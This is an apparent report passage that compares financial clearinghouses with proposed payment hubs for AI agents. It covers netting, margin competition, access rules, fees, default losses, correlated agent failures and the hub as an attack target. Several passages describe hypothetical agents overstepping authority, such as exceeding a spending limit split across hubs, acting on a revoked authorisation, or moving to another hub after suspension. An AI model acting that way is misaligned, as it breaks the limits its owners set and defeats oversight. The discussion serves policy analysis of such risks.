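Linking clearinghouses can restore the lost netting. In the earlier example, the furniture maker (A) owed the haulier (B) €100, B owed the data firm (C) €90, and C owed A €80. Suppose hub 1 handles the debts for freight and desks, and hub 2 handles the debt for data.

| | One hub | Two separate hubs | Two linked hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pays €20 | pays €20 to hub 1 | pays €20 to hub 1 |
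| B | receives €10 | receives €100 from hub 1, pays €90 to hub 2 | receives €10 from hub 1 |
| C | receives €10 | pays €80 to hub 1, receives €90 from hub 2 | receives €10 from hub 2 |
| Between hubs | nothing | nothing | hub 1 pays hub 2 €10 |
| Total that firms pay in | €20 | €190 | €20 |

With separate hubs, B needs €90 in cash for hub 2 even though hub 1 owes it more than that. If hub 1 pays late, B may default at hub 2. Linking the hubs removes this problem, but hub 2 then depends on hub 1 for the €10 that hub 2 owes C. If A fails and hub 1 cannot cover the loss, hub 2 may have to pay C out of its own funds, although A was never its customer.

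Cox, Garvin and Kelly (2013), in *Central Counterparty Links and Clearing System Exposures*, extend Duffie and Zhu's model to compare the two effects. They find that links reduce total exposure under most plausible assumptions, because the additional netting outweighs what the clearinghouses owe each other, and add that links could therefore also save collateral. This is a good argument for links in normal times, but links can make the worst case worse even when they reduce total exposure, because losses at one clearinghouse can spread to another. Linked clearinghouses would therefore need to hold collateral against each other, which would use up some of the saving.

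### Competition over margin

The US Treasury market will soon test how several clearinghouses work side by side. The Fixed Income Clearing Corporation (FICC) was long the market's only clearinghouse, but the SEC's new clearing rule has attracted CME and ICE as competitors. A dealer that buys bonds through one clearinghouse and sells them through another will have to post margin at both. FICC and CME already offer a partial remedy by letting firms that belong to both offset Treasuries at FICC against Treasury futures at CME, which reduces the margin they have to post.

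Competition could lower fees, but it also gives clearinghouses a reason to ask for too little margin. Members notice a lower margin immediately, while a shortage appears only when a large member fails. By then, the clearinghouse's owners have collected years of fees, and the other members bear much of the loss. US rules limit this by requiring clearinghouses to collect enough margin to cover at least 99% of the estimated range of losses. But each clearinghouse uses its own model, so it still has some freedom to choose one that estimates low losses. Financially strong members also have a reason to oppose low margins, because they would have to pay for the failure of weaker ones. These incentives create a danger, but they are not evidence that any of the three has set its margin too low.

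Margin can also be too low even when no clearinghouse has cut it. Selling a large holding quickly pushes the price down, so the cost of a forced sale tends to grow faster than the size of the holding. Suppose that selling $5 billion of a bond quickly costs $25 million, and selling $10 billion costs $100 million. A member with $10 billion at one clearinghouse would have to post $100 million. If it splits the bonds equally between two clearinghouses, each asks for $25 million, which is the correct amount for the $5 billion it can see. When the member fails, both clearinghouses sell the same bond in the same week, and they hold only $50 million between them to cover a cost of $100 million.

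### Which results carry over to agents

Duffie and Zhu's results apply to what agents owe in money. A hub for freight bills alone could expose a furniture maker to a loss if it owes a haulier €1,800 for transport while the haulier owes it €500 for desks. Without the hub, the furniture maker can set one debt against the other, so it loses nothing if the haulier fails. With the hub, it owes the hub €1,800 and has to claim its €500 in the haulier's bankruptcy. A hub that nets money should therefore cover all the bills between its customers, not just those from one trade.

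The model's numbers are a poor guide to agent commerce, though. Dealers owe each other money in both directions, whereas a haulier's customers nearly always owe it money and it owes its suppliers. Most pairs of firms have only one kind of deal between them, so a hub would disrupt little existing netting, but it would also add little unless a firm's customers and suppliers both used it. Many small firms deal with only a few partners, as in Garratt and Zimmerman's networks, and would gain little from joining. Garratt and Zimmerman suggest this is one reason for the legal requirement to clear centrally in finance. A clearinghouse may help the market as a whole without helping every firm, and each firm that stays out makes it less useful for the rest.

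The theorem doesn't apply to tasks, which a hub cannot net. Nor does it apply to information, because any number of hubs can hold a copy of the same record, while only one can take over a given debt. Several hubs need not leave gaps if they exchange records of who ordered what, though more companies then hold a firm's commercial secrets.

### Spending limits across several hubs

A spending limit is harder to share than a record, because two hubs must not let agents spend the same money twice. Suppose the furniture maker lets its agents spend a combined €15,000 a day. The freight agent uses hub 1 and makes five payments of €1,800, totalling €9,000. The timber agent uses hub 2 and makes three payments of €1,900, totalling €5,700. The hubs could apply the limit in several ways.

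| Arrangement | Most that agents can spend | Are the day's payments approved? | If the hubs lose contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hub applies the full limit | €30,000 | yes | no change |
| Each hub gets half | €15,000 | no, the fifth freight payment fails | no change |
| Both hubs use one counter | €15,000 | yes | a hub that can't reach the counter must stop |
| Each hub gets half and can borrow from the other | €15,000 | yes | each hub can use what it still has |

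If each hub applies the full limit, both can follow their rules while the company's agents spend twice what it intended. The situation resembles that of a member that divides its bonds between two clearinghouses. Here it works best for one hub to borrow part of the limit from the other. Hub 1 starts with €7,500 and borrows €1,500 from hub 2, which still has €6,000 to cover €5,700 of timber. The hubs need to be in contact only when one runs short, but they must be able to rely on each other's counts, because a hub that lends €1,500 and then spends it anyway breaks the limit.

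Other checks have the same weakness. If a freight agent gets no reply from hub 1 and tries again through hub 2, hub 2 has no record of the first request and may pay a second time. An agent that hub 1 has suspended can keep operating through hub 2. Hubs might also compete by checking less, as clearinghouses might compete by requiring less margin, since customers notice a refused payment sooner than a risk the hub has missed. A single hub would avoid these problems, but its faults and outages would affect everyone at once.

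### Shared rules without a single operator

Reid and colleagues call governance singular when one organisation runs every agent, and federated when several organisations share rules. Those organisations may agree the rules among themselves or accept them from a mediator, such as a marketplace. In open environments, any governance is polycentric, meaning that several independent authorities coexist and participants choose which standards to adopt.

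Even a single compulsory hub would be a federation with the hub as mediator, not singular governance in this sense, because the furniture maker and the haulier would still run their own agents. Linked hubs would be a federation by agreement. If the hubs have no common rules, an agent that deals with an agent at another hub is effectively in an open environment, however strict each hub is with its own customers.

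Email shows that a federation can work without a central operator. Any provider can deliver messages to any other because they all use the same formats and a common system of addresses. But a spammer blocked by one provider can move to another, so providers had to add ways of verifying the sender's domain and began to share lists of abusive servers. Email still has no common limit on how much one person can send, so someone with accounts at ten providers that each allow 500 messages a day can send 5,000. People can tolerate the extra unwanted messages, but a company can't tolerate payments from its account exceeding a limit in the same way.

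A common limit therefore depends on a common way of identifying the firm behind each agent. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues. An owner who can create another agent in seconds can easily get around a limit on each agent. Technical standards for verifiable identities exist, but no widely trusted body issues such identities to agents. Reid and colleagues compare the missing issuer to Let's Encrypt, a free service that made security certificates nearly universal on websites. Until agents have an equivalent, big suppliers could adopt incompatible systems.

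Withdrawing an authorisation is harder than issuing one. In an example from the same report, a company mistakenly lets a purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then notices during several days of negotiation and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. With several hubs, the change would also have to reach each hub before the agent did. Authorisations that expire quickly reduce the risk but are inconvenient for agents that run for months.

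Hubs would also have to combine some of their data to detect a fault that affects many firms. If ten thousand freight agents misread the same road closure and are split equally among five hubs, each hub receives two thousand unusual bookings, which may be too few to trigger its alarm. Reid and colleagues propose shared monitoring for federations, along with a common log in which each organisation signs the record of its own agents' actions.

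This points towards several hubs with a common register of firms, shared limits and a minimum standard for checks, rather than a single hub for everything. The case for one hub is strongest for netting, because dividing the debts between hubs always loses some of the benefit, but netting is probably one of the less valuable services for agents that mostly pay immediately. The power to halt transactions may be the hardest part to share. If one hub stops all freight bookings, agents can switch to another and spread the fault there. Reid and colleagues note that no operator can stop such a cascade alone, and that an operator who halted everyone's transactions might have no legal protection against claims for the interruption.

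## Who may connect, who owns the hub and what it charges

A hub that can halt an agent can also refuse to connect it. While hubs are voluntary, a haulier that one hub rejects can try another or ask for a bank transfer. If routing through a single hub were required, a rejected haulier would lose every customer whose orders had to go through it. Permission to connect would in effect be a licence to trade, even if a private company set the entry rules. A private owner has commercial reasons to misuse that power, though governments might misuse it too.

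### Clearing through a member

Derivatives markets already have this problem, because a firm that isn't a clearing member has to find and pay a member to clear for it. Before the Dodd-Frank Act, LCH's SwapClear required members to have $5 billion of capital and a $1 trillion swap portfolio, which only the largest dealers had.

In 2011 the CFTC barred clearinghouses from requiring a firm to hold more than $50 million in capital to clear swaps. Under the current rule, eCFR's *Participant and product eligibility*, a clearinghouse also can't require members to be swap dealers or hold a portfolio of a certain size. It must admit every firm that meets its published requirements. If it excludes a type of firm, it must show that credit risk or weak operations make this necessary.

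Much of the industry objected, according to the Federal Register's *Derivatives Clearing Organization General Provisions and Core Principles* (2011). SIFMA wanted a minimum of $300 million, and ISDA suggested $1 billion if the CFTC could not monitor risk across all clearinghouses. The CFTC calculated that a $300 million minimum would cut the number of firms able to clear at five US clearinghouses by 38% to 51%, and a $1 billion minimum by 62% to 65%.

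LCH raised the more serious objection that after a default, the surviving members have to bid for the failed firm's contracts and sometimes take them over, which a small member may not be able to do. The CFTC replied that capital requirements would rise with the risk a member brought, and that a small member could hire another firm to bid for it. ISDA thought hiring a bidder was unwise, because that firm would have no money of its own at stake and might be a competitor. The CFTC also refused to let clearinghouses set a minimum contribution to the default fund, because they could have used it to restore the old barrier.

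The lower barrier has not made client clearing much less concentrated. *How concentrated are swap clearing brokers?*, an analysis by the data vendor Clarus, finds that at the end of 2025 SwapClear had 63 members that cleared for clients, but the top five handled 75.5% of client transactions. At ICE Clear Credit, which had 12 such members, the top five handled 85%. In the United States, seven banks account for about 95% of the margin that clients must post on swaps, which came to $194 billion in March 2026.

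The number of firms clearing swaps for US clients doubled from 12 in mid-2024 to 24 in March 2026, but the eleven that don't belong to big banks, including Robinhood and Coinbase, together hold 0.1% of the margin. Clarus points out that these eleven are free of the capital rules that limit how much clearing a bank can do. Something else must be holding them back, probably the cost of connecting to several clearinghouses and clients' preference for a broker that is unlikely to fail. Futures clearing looks similar, since three large US banks lost 4.6% of the market in a year, according to Clarus' *Q2 FCM customer seg*, but other banks picked up nearly all of it.

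Small clients fare worst, because a broker has to vet and monitor a client however little it trades. The EU had planned to make its smallest class of financial firms start clearing in 2017, but postponed this to 2019 because many could not find a member to clear for them. It then exempted firms with small positions. EU law now requires members that clear for clients to offer fair and non-discriminatory terms, but explicitly does not oblige them to accept any client.

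A data firm that sells €2 road reports would be in the same position if it could reach a hub only through a payment company that took responsibility for it. The payment company would earn almost nothing from the firm and could be liable for its mistakes. A routing requirement would therefore have to either oblige the hub to connect such firms or exempt them. The EU added its exemption only after firms had spent years looking for a way to comply.

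### One owner for the exchange and the clearinghouse

Most futures exchanges belong to the same company as the clearinghouse that their trades must use. Economists call this a vertical silo. CME in Chicago and Eurex in Frankfurt are examples.

Suppose a rival exchange copies one of CME's futures and charges half the fee. If CME's clearinghouse doesn't accept the rival's trades, a trader who bought the contract at CME can't close the position by selling on the new exchange. The sale would leave the trader posting margin at both clearinghouses, which will usually cost more than the lower fee saves. The rival can't attract trades because it can't clear them where traders' existing contracts are held.

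Eurex itself ran into this problem when it entered the US market in 2004. It had arranged to clear through the company that cleared Treasury futures for the Chicago Board of Trade, the market leader. Before Eurex opened, the Board of Trade moved its clearing, including its open contracts, to CME. Eurex's US exchange never attracted much trading. In 2008 the US Department of Justice argued that exchanges' control of clearing was stifling competition in futures.

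The department contrasted futures with share options, where one clearinghouse serves all the US exchanges, so a trader can buy on one exchange and sell on another. Shared clearing made competition between the options exchanges possible, but did not bring it about on its own. The exchanges had shared a clearinghouse since the 1970s, yet they rarely competed for the most popular options until 1999, when the authorities were investigating whether they had agreed not to.

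Silos, in which one company owns both the exchange and the clearing house, also have advantages. Most new futures contracts fail, and an exchange has less reason to develop them if competitors can copy the ones that succeed and use the same pool of open contracts. A single owner can also halt trading and raise margin at the same time. In the LME's nickel crisis, common ownership helped the group act within hours, but it also gave the group a financial interest in which trades were cancelled.

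US law requires clearinghouses to clear swaps from unaffiliated trading venues on equal terms, but the rule doesn't extend to futures. The EU tried to open both markets with a 2014 regulation, MiFIR, which required clearinghouses to accept trades from rival exchanges, and exchanges to send trades to rival clearinghouses, unless this would create undue risk. The rules took effect in January 2018, but national regulators could exempt futures until July 2020, and the EU later added another year. In November 2021, four months after the last delay ended, the European Commission proposed dropping open access for futures. The main argument for the repeal, which took effect in March 2024, was that open access discouraged investment in new contracts.

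Open access for futures therefore applied in full for less than three years, and repeal was under consideration for most of that time. Few firms would build a new exchange on a right that was about to disappear, so the episode is weak evidence of whether open access works. It does show how long incumbents can delay such a rule once the market depends on them.

The investment argument for keeping competitors out is weaker for a compulsory agent hub. An exchange that develops a futures contract risks losing its own money if nobody trades it. The hub's owner takes much less of that risk if the law requires customers to use the hub.

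### Hubs that also field agents

An AI developer, a marketplace or a card network could run a hub on which its own agents also trade. The company could then see what rival agents offered and paid, slow down their requests, or design an entry test to favor its own agents.

The nearest current case is Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity, though no law obliges anyone to shop at Amazon. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can buy things through a user's Amazon account. Amazon has its own shopping assistant. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyers accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and told it to stop (*Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba, 2025). Perplexity publicly accused Amazon of bullying (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Amazon sued, and on 9 March 2026 a federal court in California ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts.

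Perplexity appealed, arguing that Amazon wanted to stifle AI rivals (Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*). The appeals court paused the order and then, on 4 August, threw it out. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the reasoning. US hacking law punishes a person who enters a computer without permission. Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions without contacting Amazon's servers directly. The court therefore reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, entered Amazon's computers. An agent with more autonomy, or one that communicated directly with the shop, might be treated differently.

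The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The court let its ruling stand on 10 September, but the ruling gave agents no right of access. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service.

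On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, and the next day it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, notes that both moves rely on contract law instead of anti-hacking law. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

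Amazon says that Muse, Meta's AI assistant, doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords, though Meta says Muse can't see them. A neutral hub could reasonably require agents to identify themselves and not store passwords, and any agent could meet both conditions. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. That objection mainly protects Amazon's own business, and a hub that doesn't run a shop would have no reason to adopt it as a rule. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

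Amazon compares itself to a restaurant that may decide whether to appear in a delivery app. The argument is fair for a single shop, because a customer whose agent is turned away can buy elsewhere. It wouldn't hold for a compulsory hub, because an agent turned away there couldn't buy from any shop required to use the hub.

### What card networks charge

A hub that sellers can't easily avoid can also charge them more. In 2005 US merchants began suing Visa, Mastercard and the banks that issue their cards, accusing them of illegally fixing interchange, the fee that a shop's bank pays to the customer's bank and passes on to the shop. A court rejected a proposed settlement in June 2024. According to *Court approves Visa-Mastercard settlement* (Dautner, 2026), Judge Brian Cogan gave preliminary approval two years later to a revised settlement covering about 12 million merchants. It would lower credit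 card fees for several years and give shops more freedom to refuse types of card with high fees.

Even the value of the deal is uncertain. BNN Bloomberg's *Visa, Mastercard US$38 billion swipe fee settlement wins U.S. judge’s approval* (2026) puts it at $38 billion, and Law360's *$200B Visa, Mastercard Swipe-Fee Deal Gets Initial Approval* at $200 billion. After 21 years, the merchants still had no final settlement. Dozens of possible class members objected, and Cogan thought it too early to tell whether they spoke for most merchants. *Why there's no end to Visa and Mastercard's fee battles with merchants* (Adams, 2026) reports that retailers' lobbyists complained within hours and that analysts predicted an appeal.

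The US Department of Justice sued Visa over its debit card business in September 2024. It alleges that Visa, which handles more than 60% of US debit payments, penalises merchants that send payments over cheaper networks and has paid potential competitors not to compete. Visa denies wrongdoing. In June 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case. A California court has since dismissed a suit by shareholders who accused Visa of concealing the same practices, because they hadn't shown that any concealment caused their losses (Law360's *Visa Beats Securities Class Action, For Good*). That ruling doesn't settle whether the practices were legal.

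If the allegations are true, Visa kept competitors small without refusing to connect anyone. An open-access rule for agent hubs would not prevent this, because a hub could admit every agent and still charge a haulier more on all its payments for sending some through another hub. Card networks have a lot to gain from being early. Sataua reports that Phil Bruno of ACI Worldwide told *Fortune* they could keep the business of agents' purchases for decades if they set the standards for it.

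### A fixed fee on a three-cent payment

A hub's fee structure can also exclude customers. Suppose the hub charges a fixed fee of 10 cents per transaction, and a haulier's agent buys single traffic readings for 3 cents each.

| Payment | Price | Fee | Fee as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight job | €1,800 | €0.10 | 0.006% |
| Road report | €2 | €0.10 | 5% |
| Traffic reading | €0.03 | €0.10 | 333% |

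A sale is worthwhile only if:

value to the buyer − cost to the seller > fee

If a reading saves the haulier 5 cents of fuel and costs the data firm 1 cent to produce, the sale creates 4 cents of value. With a fee of 10 cents, no price would leave both firms better off, so the sale doesn't happen.

A percentage fee avoids this, but large payments have to cover the cost of small ones. Suppose each transaction costs the hub 1 cent to process, and it handles 1,000 freight jobs and a million readings a day. Its costs are €10,010 and the payments total €1.83 million, so it has to charge about 0.55% to cover its costs. The fee on a reading falls to a small fraction of a cent, while a freight job pays €9.85. Freight jobs would be 0.1% of the transactions and pay 98% of the costs. A competing hub could accept only large payments, charge far less and win the hauliers' business.

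The data firm could instead bill for 500 readings at once, which would make the 10-cent fee 0.7% of a €15 bill. But the firm would be giving credit until the buyer paid, and the hub would no longer check each purchase before it took effect.

### Rules for access, prices and ownership

The lightest remedy is to require non-discriminatory access, and the CFTC's membership rule is a good model. The hub would publish its criteria, admit every agent that meets them and justify any exclusion. The CFTC also requires clearinghouses to accept or reject trades as fast as automated systems allow, whichever venue they come from. A hub for agents would need a similar rule, because a rival's agent could lose a booking through a delay of a few seconds. The main drawback is that the rules need close supervision. A hub can nearly always find a technical reason for turning a competitor away, so the regulator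 needs staff who can tell whether the reason is genuine.

A price cap prevents overcharging, but a badly designed one can raise fees on small payments. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve capped large banks' debit card interchange fees at 21 cents plus 0.05%, with an extra cent for fraud prevention. Visa had been charging a lower rate on many small purchases, 1.55% plus 4 cents. After the cap took effect, Visa raised the rate on those purchases to the maximum, and the fee on a $2 sale rose from about 7 cents to 22. A cap on fees for agents' payments would have to limit the fee as a share of the payment, at least for small sums. The regulator would also need to know the hub's costs, which the hub has a reason to exaggerate.

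A separate-ownership rule would bar a hub's owner from running its own agents on it. This would remove the owner's motive for favouritism and leave the regulator less to monitor, though the hub could still overcharge everyone. But the rule would exclude most of the companies best able to build a hub. It would also need a definition of ownership that covered, for example, a cloud company with a large stake in an AI developer. Separation is most valuable if there is only one hub, because customers can't switch to another if it is biased.

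Alternatively, the hub could be a utility that its members own, as users own the parent company of FICC, the Treasury clearinghouse. Members that pay the fees have little reason to let the utility overcharge them, but they may still want to keep competitors out. Visa and Mastercard belonged to their member banks until the 2000s, and during that time both barred members from issuing American Express or Discover cards. US courts found this illegal, but the government's lawsuit took five years. If votes in an agent hub depended on transaction volume, a few AI developers and marketplaces would probably control it.

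Under a tiered entry test, the requirements would depend on what an agent is allowed to do. An agent that makes payments of up to €10 might need only a firm that answers for it. Booking freight could require a deposit and a test of whether the agent stays within its instructions, while handling larger sums could require a more thorough test by an independent laboratory. Like spending limits, these tiers would have to apply to the firm as a whole, not to each agent.

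Tests have a fixed cost, so they can shut out small firms as a fixed fee can. If a test costs €20,000, a company whose agent makes ten million payments pays 0.2 cents per payment, while one whose agent makes ten thousand pays €2. A company might also have to pay again each time it changed the agent's underlying model. A hub could reduce the cost by accepting a single test for all firms that use the same agent, but firms would then have a reason to choose the same few agents, and more firms' agents would make the same mistakes.

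## When losses gather in the hub

If thousands of firms use the same few agents, losses from the agents' mistakes can reach the hub on the same day, and a hub that guarantees payments has to cover them all at once. Clearinghouses face a similar danger when a large member fails. Baker (2016), in *Clearinghouses for Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, agrees with Pirrong that clearinghouses transform systemic risk without removing it, and can increase or reduce it.

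### Lehman's swaps

LCH.Clearnet, the London clearinghouse that ran SwapClear, had guaranteed 66,390 of Lehman's interest-rate swaps, with a notional value of $9 trillion. It declared Lehman in default at 9:15 a.m. on 15 September 2008. By 9:40, according to Financial News, the six SwapClear traders on duty had begun hedging against further moves in interest rates. They made new trades that would gain if Lehman's swaps lost value. The traders came from member banks, which had assigned them to this task in advance.

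By 23 September, LCH.Clearnet had reduced its exposure by more than 90% (LCH.Clearnet, 2008). It then auctioned the swaps and their hedges to members in five portfolios, one for each currency, and finished on 3 October. LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008) reports that the losses stayed well within Lehman's margin, so the other members paid nothing.

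Large margins, a rehearsed plan, and many other banks' ability to value the swaps decided the outcome. Other clearinghouses had a harder time. The blog post *Lehman and the Derivative Exchanges* says that CME had to pay a dealer about 1.5 times the available collateral to take over Lehman's interest-rate positions. CME avoided a loss only because Lehman had posted excess collateral for other kinds of contract.

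### Einar Aas and the Nordic power market

Ten years later, one trader caused a loss that other members had to share. Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded electricity with his own money, was a direct member of Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm. He had bet that the gap between German and Nordic power prices would narrow. On 10 September 2018 the gap widened by many times its usual daily change, and he could not meet the margin call.

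Nasdaq auctioned Aas's contracts to a small group of members. The loss was €114 million more than his collateral could cover. Nasdaq paid €7 million of this, and the surviving members shared the other €107 million. *Loss sharing in central clearinghouses*, by Kubitza, Pelizzon and Getmansky Sherman, also reports the €107 million figure.

Aas's position was too large for its market, because few firms could take on such a big bet on Nordic power. Lehman's swaps were far bigger, but dozens of banks traded similar ones every day. The default fund worked as intended, and the clearinghouse stayed open and paid everyone it owed. But members who had never dealt with Aas lost money because Nasdaq had asked him for too little margin.

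### Three clearinghouses that failed or needed rescue

The Caisse de Liquidation cleared sugar futures in Paris. Sugar prices soared in 1974 and then collapsed, and a member with a very large bet on rising prices could not pay. The Caisse had let the position grow without demanding enough margin. It also delayed closing the position because closing it would have exposed its own losses. The authorities suspended the market, and the Caisse failed.

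A clearinghouse in Kuala Lumpur failed after six brokers defaulted on palm oil futures in 1983, owing about $70 million. Its officials had little experience of volatile markets and did not act between the first signs of trouble and the defaults.

Hong Kong's case followed the stock market crash of October 1987. The exchanges closed for four days, and when they reopened, share prices fell by about a third. The company that guaranteed the city's stock index futures had only HK$15 million of capital. The government, banks and brokers put together HK$2 billion so it could pay. One company had been monitoring traders' positions while another bore the losses, so the one with the information had little reason to act on it. RAILS would similarly separate the two roles.

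### How margin calls spread stress

A clearinghouse can also add to market stress while protecting itself. After a sharp price move, it calls for more variation margin. It often raises initial margin too, because its model now predicts bigger moves. Members have to find the cash at the same time, and some sell assets to get it, which can move prices further.

In March 2020, as the pandemic reached financial markets, clearinghouses' daily calls for variation margin peaked at about $140 billion. Initial margin requirements rose by about $300 billion over the month. Clearinghouses pass variation margin on to members who have gained, but they hold on to initial margin.

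Even a firm that has hedged sensibly can run out of cash. Suppose a power company has sold a million megawatt-hours of next year's electricity through futures at €100 each. If the price rises to €400, the company immediately owes €300 million in variation margin. It will earn the money back when it sells the electricity at the higher price, but that may be a year away.

This happened across Europe in 2022, after Russia cut gas supplies. At the end of August, the Finnish power company Fortum had about €5 billion of collateral tied up, €1 billion more than a week earlier. Finland arranged a €2.35 billion credit line for it. Finland and Sweden together offered power companies about €33 billion in loans and guarantees, partly because they feared that defaults at Nasdaq Clearing would spread to the banks.

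A hub that takes collateral from agents' owners could have the same effect. Suppose it requires collateral worth 5% of the value of unfinished jobs and raises this to 20% after a wave of failures. A haulier with €100,000 of unfinished jobs would have to find another €15,000 overnight, and its competitors would face similar demands at the same time. Holding the full price in escrow from the start avoids these sudden demands, though it ties up more money in quiet times.

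### Who pays for someone else's default

Members that clear the same contracts do not benefit equally from the guarantee. Kubitza, Pelizzon and Getmansky Sherman compare dealers, whose purchases and sales largely cancel, with traders that mostly buy or mostly sell, such as pension funds. Clearinghouses usually divide a loss in proportion to members' net positions. If a dealer has bought €100 million of a contract and sold €90 million, and a pension fund has bought €50 million, their net positions are €10 million and €50 million. The dealer would then pay €1 million of a €6 million loss, and the fund would pay €5 million.

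| Basis for sharing the loss | Dealer pays | Pension fund pays |
|---|---|---|
| Net positions (€10 million and €50 million) | €1 million | €5 million |
| Total trading (€190 million and €50 million) | €4.75 million | €1.25 million |
| Equal mix of the two (€100 million and €50 million) | €4 million | €2 million |

Under the usual rule, the pension fund pays five times as much as the dealer, although it trades much less. It also has few opposing positions for the clearinghouse to net, and it gives up some netting with its trading partners. In the model, clearing can increase expected losses from defaults for traders like the pension fund, even when it reduces losses for the market as a whole.

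Kubitza and colleagues find that dividing losses according to a suitable mix of net positions and total trading would share the benefits of clearing equally. But a clearinghouse run for profit may prefer the usual rule, because dealers gain more from it and will pay higher fees. The model counts only losses from defaults, so it leaves out other benefits such as better information about the market.

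Most firms that use agents, such as hauliers, would resemble the pension fund, while a marketplace that buys and resells transport both owes money and is owed it. If firms had to route transactions through the hub under the usual loss-sharing rule, hauliers would have to join a scheme that mainly benefited marketplaces.

A similar question is in dispute at FICC, the US Treasury clearinghouse. Its members' margin deposits also serve as the default fund, so a surviving member can lose money it posted against its own trades. In July, FICC (2026) proposed a separate fund for shared losses, funded by members in cash. It would have to cover losses beyond their margin from the two groups of affiliated members whose failure would cost the most in extreme conditions. FICC's present resources have to cover only one such group.

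Smaller brokers complain that they would be paying for the largest members, according to Law360's *Treasury Clearinghouse's Stress Fund Delayed By SEC Review*. Suppose the two largest groups could cause losses of $5 billion beyond their margin, the fund is sized to cover those losses, and members contribute in proportion to their share of the total risk. If the two groups account for 40% of that risk, they pay $2 billion and everyone else pays $3 billion.

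FICC's new rules would partly address this problem. They would protect smaller members' deposits, which are already at risk if a large member fails. FICC could also demand extra margin from members whose potential losses were unusually large. The plan would cap each member's share of the losses in any five-day period at twice its required contribution.

ISDA and FIA (2026), two trade associations for the derivatives industry, wrote to the SEC about the plan in September. They support the fund but don't want members to pay for losses that no member's default caused. According to FIA, they think the clearinghouse should hold its own capital for those losses. They also want to keep the current ten-day periods, since two defaults eight days apart could otherwise use up the cap twice. The SEC has said it needs more time to decide.

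For an agent hub, the associations' objection may matter more than the brokers' complaint. If thieves broke into the hub and stole the money it held, members would pay for the operator's poor security, which they could neither see nor control.

### Why more agents do not spread the risk

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by the Federal Reserve economists Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee, analyses how losses build up among agents that share a model. The views are the economists' own, not the Federal Reserve's. The paper uses illustrative parameters, and its conclusions follow from stated assumptions, not from data on real agents.

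They split each agent's loss into two parts. One comes from a fault in the shared model, which costs an average of *M* per agent and occurs with probability *p*. The other is the agent's own bad luck, which is independent of the other agents' and averages *μ*. As the number of agents grows, the individual losses average out but the shared one doesn't. If *q* is the share of worst cases that a supervisor cares about, and *p* is no larger than *q*, the average loss per agent in those cases approaches:

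*M* × *p* / *q* + *μ*

Suppose a shared fault has a 1% chance of occurring and would cost each agent €1,000, while other losses average €20 per agent. The expected loss is €30 per agent, but the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is €220 per agent. Adding more agents doesn't reduce that average. If the same faults struck agents independently, it would fall towards €30 as the number of agents grew.

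In one simulation, covering losses 99% of the time takes $2,245 for a single agent. Pooling 256 independent agents lowers this to $153 each, or about $39,000 in total. If all 256 run on one model, pooling lowers it only to $782 each, or about $200,000 in total.

Using different models may not solve the problem. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents with no model in common can still fail together if they copy one another more under stress.

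### What monitoring can prevent

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that irreversible harm, such as a leak of private records, has no equivalent of bank capital, because no payment can undo it. They also argue that monitoring can't reduce the chance of it. If irreversible acts occur at an average rate *r* per year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is:

1 − e^(−*r* × *t*)

At a rate of 0.02 a year, the chance over five years is about 9.5%. Removing half of the agents' dangerous permissions might halve the rate and reduce the chance to 4.9%, but adding monitors would leave it at 9.5%.

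The result assumes that the act takes no time, so a monitor can detect it only after it is complete. It also assumes that the rate depends only on what agents are able to do. If a payment takes an hour to become final, a monitor has an hour to stop it. Nagaraj and Lee accept this but count the delay as prevention, along with spending limits and withheld permissions. By their definition, the gateway checks described earlier are prevention too. They object to relying on alarms after the event but do not argue against hubs.

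The assumptions also leave out monitoring that can prevent irreversible acts by halting an agent at the first sign of trouble, because in the model no intervention changes the rate of such acts. The formula gives the chance of at least one such act but not the total damage, which an early alarm can limit, as it could have at Knight Capital.

### The hub as a target

A hub that settles payments for many firms also attracts attackers. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an attacker chooses between the shared system and a single firm. The damage from attacking the shared system grows with the number of firms connected to it, but the cost of the attack does not. For an attacker who values each euro of damage at one euro, the shared system is the better target when:

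number of firms > (cost of attacking the hub − cost of attacking one firm + damage to one firm) / damage per firm through the hub

Suppose attacking the hub costs €5 million, including the expected punishment, while attacking a single firm costs €10,000 and does €50,000 of damage. If an attack through the hub does €1,000 of damage to each firm, the hub becomes the better target, measured by damage minus cost, once it has more than 5,040 firms. Raising the cost of attacking it to €10 million raises the threshold to 10,040. An attacker backed by a state may not fear punishment, so its threshold would be lower.

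The hub could spend more on security as it grew, since more firms would be paying fees. If each new firm raised the cost of an attack by more than €1,000, the hub would never become the better target under these assumptions. But the cost of an attack may not rise in proportion to security spending.

Past attacks may also be a poor guide to future ones. Criminals looking for profit mostly choose easy targets, so a hub could go years without a serious attack and still be the first choice of someone who wanted to cause disruption.

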